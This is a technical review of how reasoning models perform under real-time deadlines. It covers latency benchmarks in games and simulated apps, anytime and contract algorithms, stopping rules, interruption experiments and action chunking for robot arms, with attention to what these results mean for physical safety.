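In a further study, Barazandeh and colleagues gave four Anthropic models the same 480 decisions to make. The researchers defined difficulty using two simple rules. One accepts a sample if the latest quality reading is at least 0.8, and the other accepts it if the average reading is at least 0.8. A decision was easy if both rules gave the best answer, conflicting if only one did, and hard if neither did. Each level made up a third of the test, although only 2.5% of ordinary decisions are hard.

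| Points delivered per decision | 2.1 s | 4 s | 10 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, fast | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Sonnet 5.5, fast | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking, faster output | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 |
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 |

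The exact program would have delivered 0.476. Opus came close to that with a 60-second deadline, but with a 2.1-second deadline it delivered less than any other configuration. The same model with faster output, at twice the price per token, was the best choice for deadlines of 4 seconds or more, though the quality of its decisions was nearly the same.

The thinking models took longer on hard decisions. Standard Opus's median latency rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones, and Fable's rose from 1.3 to 10.2. Opus chose the best action in 88% of hard decisions, but rarely within 2.1 seconds. Sonnet answered in time and chose correctly in only 17% of them. At 2.1 seconds, no configuration delivered more than 0.044 of a possible 0.422 points on hard decisions. With a deadline this short, the models were of little use where the simple rules failed, which is where a designer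 would most want a reasoning model.

Stating the true deadline in the prompt did not noticeably help. For Haiku with thinking and for Opus, it changed the delivered value by at most 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. The comparison covers only one provider over about an hour, so the models' ranking matters less than how much that ranking changed with the deadline.

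### Agents in a world that does not pause

Each of these decisions was independent of the others. In a control loop, a late answer also changes the situation the agent faces at its next decision, and the agent can fall further behind with each step.

A software agent faces this problem when other people act while it is thinking. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,120 scenarios in a simulated phone with twelve apps, including messages, a calendar and cabs. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one timed scenario, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A separate program checks whether each action that changes something was correct and fell within its time window.

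| GPT-5, effort setting | Untimed tasks with many actions | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

More reasoning effort helped in the untimed tasks and hurt in the timed ones. GPT-5 at high effort completed none of the timed tasks under the normal clock, but it completed 34.4% when Froger and colleagues made thinking take no simulated time, so its failure was largely due to latency. With the same change, Claude 4 Sonnet improved from 8.1% to 26.7%.

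Thinking does not always slow down a whole task. The thinking version of Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps, and it scored about the same as the ordinary version on timed tasks, at 8.5%. These models date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Some of the remaining failures were unrelated to latency or reasoning, because certain scenarios require several actions almost at once and the test agent could make only one tool call at a time.

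### Combining a fast and a slow model

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep moving while a model thinks. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake a growing snake collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked two cooks prepare soup together. The researchers measured time in tokens so that the results do not depend on the hardware. The game advances one step each time the agent has generated a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the slowest pace to 4,000 at the fastest. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the player or snake continues in the same direction by default, and the cook stands still.

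The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which thought for as long as it needed and then issued a series of moves. The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, a model without extended thinking, and chose one move per step. A third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models in parallel. Its planning thread reasoned without interruption. Near the end of each step, its reactive thread read the latest game state and the planning thread's output so far, then chose a move.

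The scores below are averages over the three games at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per step | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent's score collapsed when the deadline was shortened from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens per step, as its plans began to arrive too late for the situation they described. The reactive agent always acted on time but did badly on harder games. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 at the easy level to 0.15 at the hard one, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

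In a recorded game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent recognised the trap but was still working from a position two steps old, and the snake hit a wall. AgileThinker's reactive thread read the warning in the unfinished reasoning and steered towards safer food.

Running two models can work less well than running one. In Snake at 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent alone scored 0.48 and AgileThinker scored 0.42. AgileThinker also needs access to unfinished reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not provide. Wen and colleagues therefore tried a version with Gemini 2.5 Flash in which the reactive thread could read only finished plans. In Freeway, that version's score fell from 0.92 at the slowest pace to 0.26 at the fastest. AgileThinker with DeepSeek still scored 0.62 at the fastest pace, which suggests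 that reading partial reasoning helps, although the models also differ in other ways.

The slow model can also write a program for the fast part of the system to run. In one variant of the planning agent, R1 wrote a short program that read the current state at every step and chose the move. In Freeway at 8,000 tokens per step, this variant scored 0.70, compared with 0.23 for a fixed series of moves. A simple search program plays Freeway well. The programs scored only 0.18 in Snake, which has no such simple solution.

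### Doing the slow thinking between games

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real time instead of tokens. Its RealtimeBench (a different test from Tang and colleagues' Realtime-Bench) has 180 tasks in six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The previous command stays in force while a model computes the next one. The researchers ran the tasks both with the game paused during each answer and with the game running.

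One experiment compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per answer, with Jev, a decision model that scores a list of permitted actions and took about half a second. When the games paused while the models decided, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games and averaged 43.9 out of 100, against 28.3 for Jev. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 and Jev averaged 13.5. GPT-6.1-sol's live score in Snake corresponds to about one piece of food in ten games.

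Speed alone was not enough either. Open-Jev-2B, which answered in 0.41 seconds, averaged only 1.65, and none of the 13 models tested exceeded 16.62. Jev did no worse under the live clock in Bird, a game of flying through gaps between pipes. Models in that game choose a schedule of wing flaps in advance, which may make a delay less harmful.

Pan and colleagues then used the slow model as a teacher, in a method called Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement (TORSI). After Jev plays some practice games, GPT-6.1-sol analyzes Jev's failures and tests corrections from saved positions with the game paused. It then writes instructions such as "release the jump button before starting another jump". Jev tries them under the live clock, and the teacher revises them. The system adopts new instructions only if they raise Jev's score on separate validation tasks. During a game, Jev acts without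 calling the teacher.

Two rounds of this raised Jev's average on the test tasks from 13.5 to 24.2, and its scores improved in all six games. That is still below the 28.3 it had scored in paused games without any instructions. Both kinds of practice appear to matter, since after one round Jev averaged 19.4 with the full method but between 13.1 and 14.1 when the researchers left out the teacher's practice, Jev's practice or both. The same instructions raised the averages of three other models, although one got worse at two games.

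Each game had only ten test tasks, so the results for individual games are rough. In Temple, an obstacle course, the adopted instructions scored 47 on the validation tasks and 25 on the test tasks. The method also requires an environment that the teacher can pause and reset. A robot's designers would need a simulator, and instructions that work there might fail on the real machine.

### Training under a live clock

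TORSI changes the fast model's instructions but not its weights. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to stop thinking. They trained it on versions of Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing traffic, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

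They made three changes to ordinary training. The game kept moving while the model reasoned, so the model could lose the reward by answering too slowly. New observations entered the model's reasoning as soon as they occurred, whereas an ordinary agent sees nothing new until it has acted. The game also began slowly, at 1,600 tokens per step, and sped up during training.

In Snake at 50 tokens per step, the model scored 0.02 out of 1 after ordinary training with the game paused. Training with the game running raised the score to 0.55. Adding the observations raised it to 0.60, and then adding the gradual speed-up raised it to 0.85. Across all speeds tested, the fully trained model beat the best agent trained without a live clock by 33% on familiar tasks and 55% on new ones.

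Schneider and colleagues also separated failures caused by a wrong action from those caused by acting too late. The figures below are for a new Frogger task at 50 tokens per step, in which the frog had to cross the road and return.

| Training | Failed through a wrong action | Failed by not acting in time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game paused during thinking | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forced answer at the token limit | 75.8% | 0% | 24.2% |
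| Full live-clock training | 11.7% | 19.0% | 69.3% |

The model trained in paused games never made a wrong move, but it never won because it moved too late. Forcing an answer at the time limit eliminated late failures, but most of the answers were wrong. Training with a live clock reduced both late and wrong answers because the model could think longer when waiting was safe and act sooner when it wasn't.

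Even so, the trained model failed in almost a third of the games. The researchers also point out that nobody can slow down the physical world for the early stages of training. A simulator can be slowed down, but they tested only one small model in two-dimensional games with a few possible moves.

### From game scores to physical safety

Experiments with games and synthetic decisions can disprove a safety claim more easily than they can establish one. Running the same tasks with and without the clock running isolates the effect of latency, which is hard to do on a road or in a hospital. The results are enough to reject the assumption that a model that decides well in a paused test will also control a moving system well. The cause of failure is the same in a physical machine, where the old command stays in force while the situation changes.

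The numbers from these tests don't apply directly to vehicle control. At DeepSeek's speed of 0.047 seconds per token, the fastest setting in Real-Time Reasoning Gym gives the agent just over three minutes per step. Wen and colleagues allowed six minutes when they repeated the test in real time. AgileThinker again did best in all three games, but that result doesn't show how it would perform in a vehicle that has 1.6 seconds to begin braking. Schneider and colleagues' 50 tokens are closer to that time, taking about 1.4 seconds at the speed Qwen3-8B reached on its lightly loaded server. However, counting tokens instead of time leaves out the queues and slow generation that delayed answers on the busy server. RealtimeBench uses real time, but it gives the models a written description of the game, so it leaves out the time and errors of interpreting a camera image.

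The cost of a mistake matters even more. A collision in Freeway only sends the player back to the start, and in the laboratory decisions a bad sample costs exactly as much as a good one earns. Suppose instead that the delivery robot earns 1 point for correctly driving on and loses C points for hitting someone. If the path is clear with probability p, driving on is worth more than stopping only when

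p − C(1 − p) > 0, or p > C/(1 + C)

With C = 1, the robot should drive on if the path is more likely clear than not, but with C = 1,000 it has to be at least 99.9% sure. Stopping is then the best action much more often, so a reasoning model has fewer chances to improve on the fallback. One wrong "drive on" also cancels a thousand correct ones. A mode that delivers more on average in the laboratory could easily deliver less here.

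A simple rule may also do as well as a reasoning model when the fallback is nearly always right. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this with simulated laboratory faults that occurred in 1% of cases. A rule that calculated the probability of a fault and compared it with fixed thresholds needed almost no time and had a regret of 0.005 on that test's scale. Haiku did slightly worse with medium-effort thinking, at 0.015, and much worse without thinking, at 4.57.

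Such tests also cover too few cases to show that failures are rare. Even if an agent had won all 2,048 games in one of Schneider and colleagues' evaluations, and the games had been independent, the result would only show with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 680 games. A robot that makes hundreds of decisions a day could make 680 within a few days.

Designers of a physical machine can still use the method of these experiments. They can replay recorded situations from their own robot and note when each answer arrived, which action the robot would have executed, and how bad the outcome would have been. The average outcome shows whether thinking is useful. For safety, they also have to examine each case in which the answer was late and the fallback action was wrong.

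## Algorithms that can be stopped early, and whether reasoning models are among them

A reasoning model normally gives its answer only at the end of its thinking, so a controller that runs out of time gets nothing and has to use the fallback. It would need the fallback less often if it could get the model's best answer so far. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have designed algorithms that can provide this, which Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy named anytime algorithms in 1988. An anytime algorithm returns a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and a better one if it has had more time.

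Many robots plan their routes this way. *Learning When to Quit* (Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2021) describes planners that first look for any path to the goal that avoids the obstacles, then improve it as time allows. A robot that has to set off early may take a longer route than necessary, but that route will still avoid the obstacles. Imprecise computation divides the work in the same way.

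Algorithms that can be stopped early suit problems where calculating the best possible answer would take too long or cost more than the answer is worth. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems that combine several of these algorithms.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile gives the quality of an algorithm's answer for each amount of computing time. Developers usually measure it by stopping the algorithm at different times on many test problems and averaging the results.

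*Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) reports the numbers needed to draw such a profile for a reasoning model. Zheng and Chen gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 768 multiple-choice questions about logic and science and capped its thinking at different lengths. A small trained add-on, called the reader, then picked an answer based on the model's internal state.

| Thinking cap | Correct answers | Average time |
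|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 71.0% | 0.08 s |
| 512 tokens | 77.1% | 4.8 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 85.6% | 9.4 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 87.1% | 17.4 s |

The first 512 tokens added 6.1 percentage points, the next 512 added 8.5, and the last 1,024 added only 1.6, so the gains did not shrink steadily.

A single run can differ greatly from the average. Sung and colleagues ran a route planner 20 times on a problem where a wall had a narrow gap in the middle and a wide opening further along. The planner tended to find the detour through the opening first, and its path became much shorter once it found the gap. Whether and when it found the gap varied between runs because the planner searches partly at random.

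### Interruptible and contract algorithms

An interruptible algorithm can return an answer at any moment without notice, while a contract algorithm must be given its time limit at the start and may have no answer until that limit is reached. For example, a contract route planner with ten seconds might divide the map into the smallest squares it can process in that time, and after nine seconds it would still have no route.

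Any interruptible algorithm can serve as a contract algorithm, since it can be stopped at the agreed time. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) proposed a way to make a contract algorithm interruptible. The system runs the algorithm with a budget of 1 second, stores the answer, and starts again with budgets of 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the last completed run.

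| Budget of the run | Finishes at |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s |
| 2 s | 3 s |
| 4 s | 7 s |
| 8 s | 15 s |
| 16 s | 31 s |

The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. At 30.9 seconds, the 16-second run is almost complete, but the system can return only the answer from the 8-second run. If it had known the deadline, it could have used all 30.9 seconds for one run, 3.9 times as long as the 8-second run.

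This ratio never reaches four. The run with budget 2ᵏ finishes at time

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

and the next run finishes at 2ᵏ⁺² − 1. An interruption at a time t between the two returns the answer from the run with budget 2ᵏ. Since t is less than 2ᵏ⁺², which is 4 · 2ᵏ, that budget was more than t/4. The interruptible version therefore needs at most four times as long as a contract algorithm that knows its deadline, provided the interruption does not come before the first run has finished.

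If the budgets grow by a factor b instead of 2, the same calculation gives a worst-case ratio of b²/(b − 1). This is 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for both b = 1.5 and b = 3. The ratio is higher on either side of 2 because slower growth wastes more time on earlier runs and faster growth means a longer wait for the next result. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* showed that no sequence of budgets on a single processor can guarantee a ratio below 4. A designer who knows how likely an interruption is at each moment can choose a sequence that does better on average.

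A reasoning model with a thinking budget resembles a contract algorithm, because the developer sets the budget in advance and the answer comes at the end. A designer could make it interruptible by asking the same question repeatedly, doubling the budget each time. But on Barazandeh and colleagues' lightly loaded server, each request waited about 2 seconds for its first token, so runs shorter than that would produce nothing. Sending all the requests at once would avoid the repeated wait but slow every answer on a shared server.

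The construction also assumes that every run finishes within its budget and that a larger budget never gives a worse answer. A token cap does not limit the time a run takes on a busy server, and in some tests reasoning models did worse with more thinking.

### Deciding whether to keep thinking

An algorithm that can stop at any time needs a way to decide when to stop. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. A stopping rule compares the expected improvement in the answer with the harm from the extra delay.

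In the rule that Sung and colleagues use, q is the quality of the current answer and t the time spent, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of stopping is

U(q, t) = wq − (1 − w)t

where the weight w expresses how much quality matters compared with time. If Hᵢ is the record of the quality up to step i, the planner should continue if and only if some later step j satisfies

E[U(qⱼ, tⱼ) | Hᵢ] > U(qᵢ, tᵢ)

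The left side is the expected value of stopping at that later step, given what has happened so far.

Suppose, for example, that each second of delay in Zheng and Chen's profile is as bad as losing 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Answering without thinking is then worth 71.0 − 1.5 × 0.08, or about 70.9 points. The value is 69.9 points after 512 tokens, 71.4 after 1,024 and 61.0 after 2,048. The model should therefore think for 1,024 tokens, even though stopping at 512 would be worse than not thinking at all. If each second of delay were as bad as losing 2 points, the model should answer immediately.

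These are averages, and a controller often has more information about the question at hand. If an answer already has a 95% chance of being right, more thinking can add at most 5 points. Delay loses 1.5 points per second, so that gain can offset at most 3.3 seconds of thinking, however hard the average question is.

Estimating the result for every later time can itself take too long. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) therefore uses an approximation. It estimates the value of computation, which is the difference in long-term value between thinking for one more step and acting now, by assuming that the agent will not think again after that step. With steps of 512 tokens and a penalty of 1.5 points per second, an agent using this approximation would answer immediately and miss the better result at 1,024 tokens. The approximation nevertheless worked well in Lin's simulated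 tests.

Lin also explains why thinking has a downside even when no deadline is near. A drone in the air must use energy to hold its position while it thinks, or it drifts into a different situation.

A constant penalty per second of delay describes a soft deadline. With a hard deadline, delay may do no harm until the deadline passes, and then the harm is enormous. If the deadline is known, the controller can let the model run until the last moment the system can still act. *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 1993) covers planning with a known deadline but leaves aside the harder case in which an unpredictable event forces the agent to act.

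A person could step into the robot's corridor at any moment. If the chance of this is 2% in any given second, an answer that takes 39 seconds will be ready beforehand only about 45% of the time. An interruptible algorithm would almost always have something to return, so its advantage is greatest when the deadline is unpredictable.

### The difficulty of dividing thinking time

A robot may have several questions to think about before the same deadline. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that has to plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. It knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of planning time. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all its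 time on the third city. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company has to know how long it has before it starts planning.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They turn each item into a task that yields nothing for a time equal to the item's weight and then improves until the gain equals the item's value. Deciding which tasks to start is then as hard as deciding which items to pack.

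The difficulty comes from the flat start of these profiles. In the average profile of Qwen3.5-4B, each extra second does not always bring less improvement than the one before. If it did, a scheduler could simply give each slice of time to the task that gains most from it.

Two related problems are also hard. Choosing which possible actions to evaluate before time runs out is NP-hard, even if each action needs only one check. Choosing which tests to run to identify the agent's situation is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

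A robot at the edge of a gap may need to test whether the gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping a small object and listening for the impact. The deadline affects what the robot should think about first, as well as when it should stop.

The time needed to carry out a plan can make the problem harder still. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whose bus leaves in 30 minutes. The person can take several routes to the station but doesn't know how long each would take to work out or to travel. The paper proves that dividing planning time between such options is NP-hard, but its fast approximate method did almost as well in tests as a much slower search.

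These results concern the worst cases of large problems. A robot with three questions and ten possible time budgets for each can compare all 1,000 combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm write that they do not mean their results as an argument against metareasoning. But metareasoning uses some of the time available before the deadline, and Lin points out that deciding how much time to give it is another problem of the same kind, which leads to an endless regress. In a control loop, a simple stopping rule with a known running time is therefore safer than an optimal rule whose running time is unknown.

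### What happens when someone interrupts a reasoning model

To count as interruptible, a reasoning model must answer promptly at any point in its thinking, and its answers should improve the longer it thinks. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements on mathematics and programming problems. They let each model finish its thinking once, cut the recorded thinking at points between 10% and 90% of its length, and had the model continue from there. Their main results are for three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

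For a hard interrupt, the researchers inserted the marker that ends the thinking, which forced the model to answer. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of thinking before the interruption, though in a few cases a late interruption gave slightly better results than no interruption.

However, when interrupted early on a hard problem, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. It made some answers up to ten times as long as those given after complete thinking. If a 300-token answer grew to 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B would need 84 seconds instead of 8 to write it on the lightly loaded server. Leakage also inflates the accuracy figures, because some of the reasoning behind an "interrupted" answer took place after the interruption.

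In a stricter version, the researchers also wrote the beginning of the answer, such as the box that mathematical results go in. This tended to shorten the answers to mathematics problems but made them less accurate. It had little effect on programming problems, because the models continued to reason in the comments of their code. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in a further test, often kept reasoning after giving its answer. A controller can handle this by acting as soon as the answer is complete.

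A soft interrupt tells the model to answer faster but lets it continue thinking. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B generally became briefer, while Magistral hardly changed. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems. On hard ones, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes broke off their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. This behavior, which Wu and colleagues call panic, lowered accuracy by up to 30%. When the instruction came near the end of the thinking, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they spent extra tokens on the instruction.

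Chain of Draft, a prompting method that asks for compact reasoning from the start, did not solve these problems in Qwen3-8B. After a hard interrupt at 30% of the thinking, the model's answers to programming problems were still 6.27 times as long as without an interruption. After a soft interrupt at the same point, it panicked on 13.1% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 3.8% without Chain of Draft.

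A control loop also produces new observations while the model is thinking. To imitate this, Wu and colleagues corrected some problems midway. In one programming problem, for instance, an update changed the lowest possible score from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when such updates came late. Often the model questioned the correction and continued with the original version. The researchers then added a sentence, written as the model's own thought, stating that the update really came from the user. This eliminated the losses on two easier sets of mathematics problems but only reduced them on competition mathematics and programming. An anytime algorithm is not required to accept new information, so a model could fully qualify as one and still fail in this way.

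In the main tests, the researchers interrupted the model after a given fraction of its total thinking, but a real deadline comes after a given time. After ten seconds, a model may have finished an easy question and barely started a hard one. The researchers repeated the tests with fixed numbers of tokens and found similar trends. They could not run the full tests on closed models, because the providers' interfaces do not let users intervene in the thinking. The results are therefore better evidence of which failures to look for in a current model than of how often they occur.

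### Training and prompting models for early answers

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model only for the answer it gives after all its thinking, so nothing in this training encourages a usable answer halfway. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, changed the reward. During training, they let a model think for up to 8,000 tokens and had it write short answers based on the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The model then learned to maximise

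Σ Pⱼ · r(bⱼ)

where r(bⱼ) is the average reward for answers after bⱼ tokens of thinking, and Pⱼ is the probability the researchers assigned to that budget.

Rewards at several stopping points make it easier to identify which part of the thinking helped. Budget relative policy optimization compares the rewards after a given token with a baseline. Early in the thinking, the baseline comes mostly from other attempts at the same question. Later, it depends more on the rewards at earlier stopping points in the same attempt. The model therefore gets little credit for thinking further after it has reached the right answer.

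The following results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five sets of math problems. The first column of figures shows accuracy averaged over 32 thinking budgets, spaced 250 tokens apart.

| Training | Average over 32 budgets | Full budget of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, reward at the full budget only | 44.9% | 52.7% |
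| New method, equal weight on four budgets | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Training for early answers did not noticeably reduce accuracy at the full budget. But 1.9 of the 3.0 points gained over ordinary reinforcement learning also appeared when the thinking was rewarded only at the full budget. Those 1.9 points came from other parts of the method, such as separately training the model to write answers from unfinished thinking.

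A model can also improve without any change to its weights. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) had models make 64 attempts at each task and cut all the attempts at the same lengths. They scored the answers, picked pairs of good and bad reasoning of equal length, and put these pairs in the prompt as examples of what to do and what to avoid.

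To measure the effect, the researchers defined an Anytime Index, which is higher the sooner a model reaches good answers. The method raised the average index across trip planning, competition mathematics and science questions from 54.7 to 65.8 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 47.6 to 51.6 for Grok-3. All seven models improved, although most gained only a few points. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's gain came from trip planning, and its index in mathematics fell slightly.

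The index can hide a drop in accuracy with more thinking, because at each budget it uses the best score up to that point. With ordinary prompting, GPT-OSS-120B had an index of 54.4 in competition mathematics, but its accuracy averaged 43.9% over all budgets and was 32.0% at the largest one. A controller would benefit from the earlier, higher accuracy only if it could detect that the model should have stopped sooner.

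### Accepting an answer before the thinking ends

A controller can also watch the model's current answer and end the thinking once that answer seems certain enough. The reader that Zheng and Chen trained makes this possible, because it assigns a probability to each candidate answer based on unfinished thinking. Their controller first uses the reader without any thinking and decides whether thinking is likely to help. If so, the model starts to reason, and the controller consults the reader again at selected points. It accepts the current answer and cancels the rest of the thinking if

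1 − H/log K ≥ 0.70

Here K is the number of candidate answers and H is the entropy of their probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. With three candidates, one must have a probability of about 92% to meet the condition if the other two are equally likely.

The controller answered 84.4% of the 768 questions correctly in an average of 5.1 seconds. A fixed cap of 1,024 tokens gave 85.6% in 9.4 seconds. In another run, letting the controller stop early cut the average time by 34%, from 7.5 to 5.0 seconds, and reduced the number of correct answers from 654 to 652.

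The controller stopped the model's thinking early on 369 questions in that run, and 25 of the answers it accepted were wrong. When the model kept thinking about those 25 questions, 23 of its answers stayed wrong, so very few of the errors came from stopping too early.

Complex rules for when to consult the reader may be unnecessary. A simpler controller, tuned on other questions, got as many answers right as the one with learned rules (648 each), and repeated measurements showed no clear difference in speed.

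Choosing from a list also prevents reasoning leakage, since the reader doesn't write any text. Choosing without thinking first took only 0.08 seconds on an otherwise idle processor. A robot's designer could use the same approach for a short list of actions such as stopping, slowing down or driving on. It would not work for a question whose possible answers haven't been listed in advance.

### Why a good average is not a guarantee

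Current reasoning models meet part of the definition of an anytime algorithm. A system with access to the model's thinking can force an answer at any point, and average answer quality usually rises with thinking time. AgileThinker used unfinished reasoning effectively in games. Restricting the model to a fixed list of answers or tightly capping their length keeps the delay after an interruption short, but guaranteeing a limit on that delay also requires hardware that other users cannot slow down.

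There is no assurance that giving a reasoning model more time will not make a particular answer worse. A route planner can measure the length of each path and keep the shortest, but a reasoning model usually has no such measure of which answer is right, so it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. This can happen even when average accuracy rises. If ten more seconds of thinking correct 15 answers out of 100 and spoil 5, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, but five decisions would have been better without the extra time.

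Classical algorithms can have the same weakness. Dean and colleagues planned movements for a simulated robot on one floor of a university building. Their program began with a small subset of the possible situations and added more as time allowed. They could not guarantee that each new plan would be better than the last, and hoped only that plans would improve on average over many starting points and goals.

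Training a model to maximise average performance does not remove the problem. Qi and colleagues note that doing well at every budget is a stronger requirement than maximising expected performance over a range of budgets. Even a model with high accuracy at every budget can be wrong in a particular case, such as that of the person in the corridor.

Average accuracy at a deadline can also overstate the accuracy of answers that the deadline cuts short. Suppose a model finishes 80% of questions in time and gets 95% of those right, but only 45% of its interrupted answers are correct. Average accuracy is 85%, but an answer the controller gets by interrupting the model is more likely wrong than right. The controller should estimate the reliability of such an answer from the accuracy of interrupted answers to similar questions.

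Checking the model's certainty reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. Zheng and Chen point out that their threshold is not a probability of being correct. About one in 15 of the answers their controller accepted early was wrong. A robot with the same error rate and independent errors would have a 75% chance of making at least one error in 20 decisions.

Stopping a route planner early only makes the robot's path a few metres longer, because every path the planner returns avoids the known obstacles. A choice between stopping and driving on has no slightly worse option, and if an interrupted model wrongly chooses to drive on, the robot may hit someone. A forced answer can therefore replace the fallback only if the system has another way to ensure the action is safe.

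## Acting on an answer about a world that has moved on

An answer can meet its deadline and still be stale, because the world keeps changing after the observation it is based on. Suppose a robot arm receives 50 commands a second, one every 20 ms, from a model with a latency of 200 ms. When the arm executes a command, the observation used to compute it is at least ten control steps old. A cube on a conveyor belt moving at 0.3 m/s has shifted 6 cm in that time. If the gripper can be at most 1 cm off, the observation can be at most 33 ms old, which is less than two control steps.

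A timer that checks the deadline does not detect a stale answer. *RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the observation age, the time from receiving a camera image to sending an action based on it. The harm from a given age depends on what has moved and how predictably. A controller given the belt's speed can aim 6 cm ahead, but it cannot allow for a person who changes direction after the camera took the image.

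### Moving while the model computes

Each call to a vision-language-action model returns a series of movements, which robotics researchers call an action chunk. The model π0.5 returns 50 movements, enough for one second at 50 movements a second. The robot usually executes only some of them, for example 25, before it switches to a newer chunk.

Chunks keep the robot moving, but its actions are based on older observations. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leave No Observation Behind* that if the latency is d control steps and the robot executes k movements from each chunk, those observations are between d and d + k steps old. With a latency of 200 ms and 25 movements per chunk, their age rises from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds before the next chunk takes over, and the cube moves 21 cm in 0.7 seconds.

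The simplest way to use chunks is to have the arm execute its 25 movements, hold its position during the next call and then continue. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes tests with π0.5 in which a call took about 90 ms, including the network. With 200 ms of added delay, an arm working this way would have stood still for more than a third of the time. The pauses are tolerable when the objects on the table don't move, but they also change how the arm moves, so the model has to control motions unlike those it learned from.

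Naive asynchronous execution avoids the pauses. The robot requests the next chunk while it is still executing the current one, and switches as soon as the new chunk arrives. It skips the first d movements of the new chunk, since their time has passed. If the old chunk was taking the arm over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, the arm jerks from one path to the other at the switch. Averaging the two chunks doesn't help, because the average path leads into the obstacle. When Black and colleagues tried averaging with 100 or 200 ms of added delay, the arms shook so much that they triggered their protective stop.

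### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk fit the one already under way. It applies to models that generate movements by refining random noise in several steps.

While the robot executes the current chunk, a background program takes the latest observation and estimates d, the number of control steps the next call will last. To be cautious, it uses the longest of several recent delays. The robot will execute the next d movements of the old chunk during the call, so the program freezes them as the beginning of the new chunk. The model then fills in the rest to match, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. At each refinement step, a correction pulls the new chunk towards the frozen movements.

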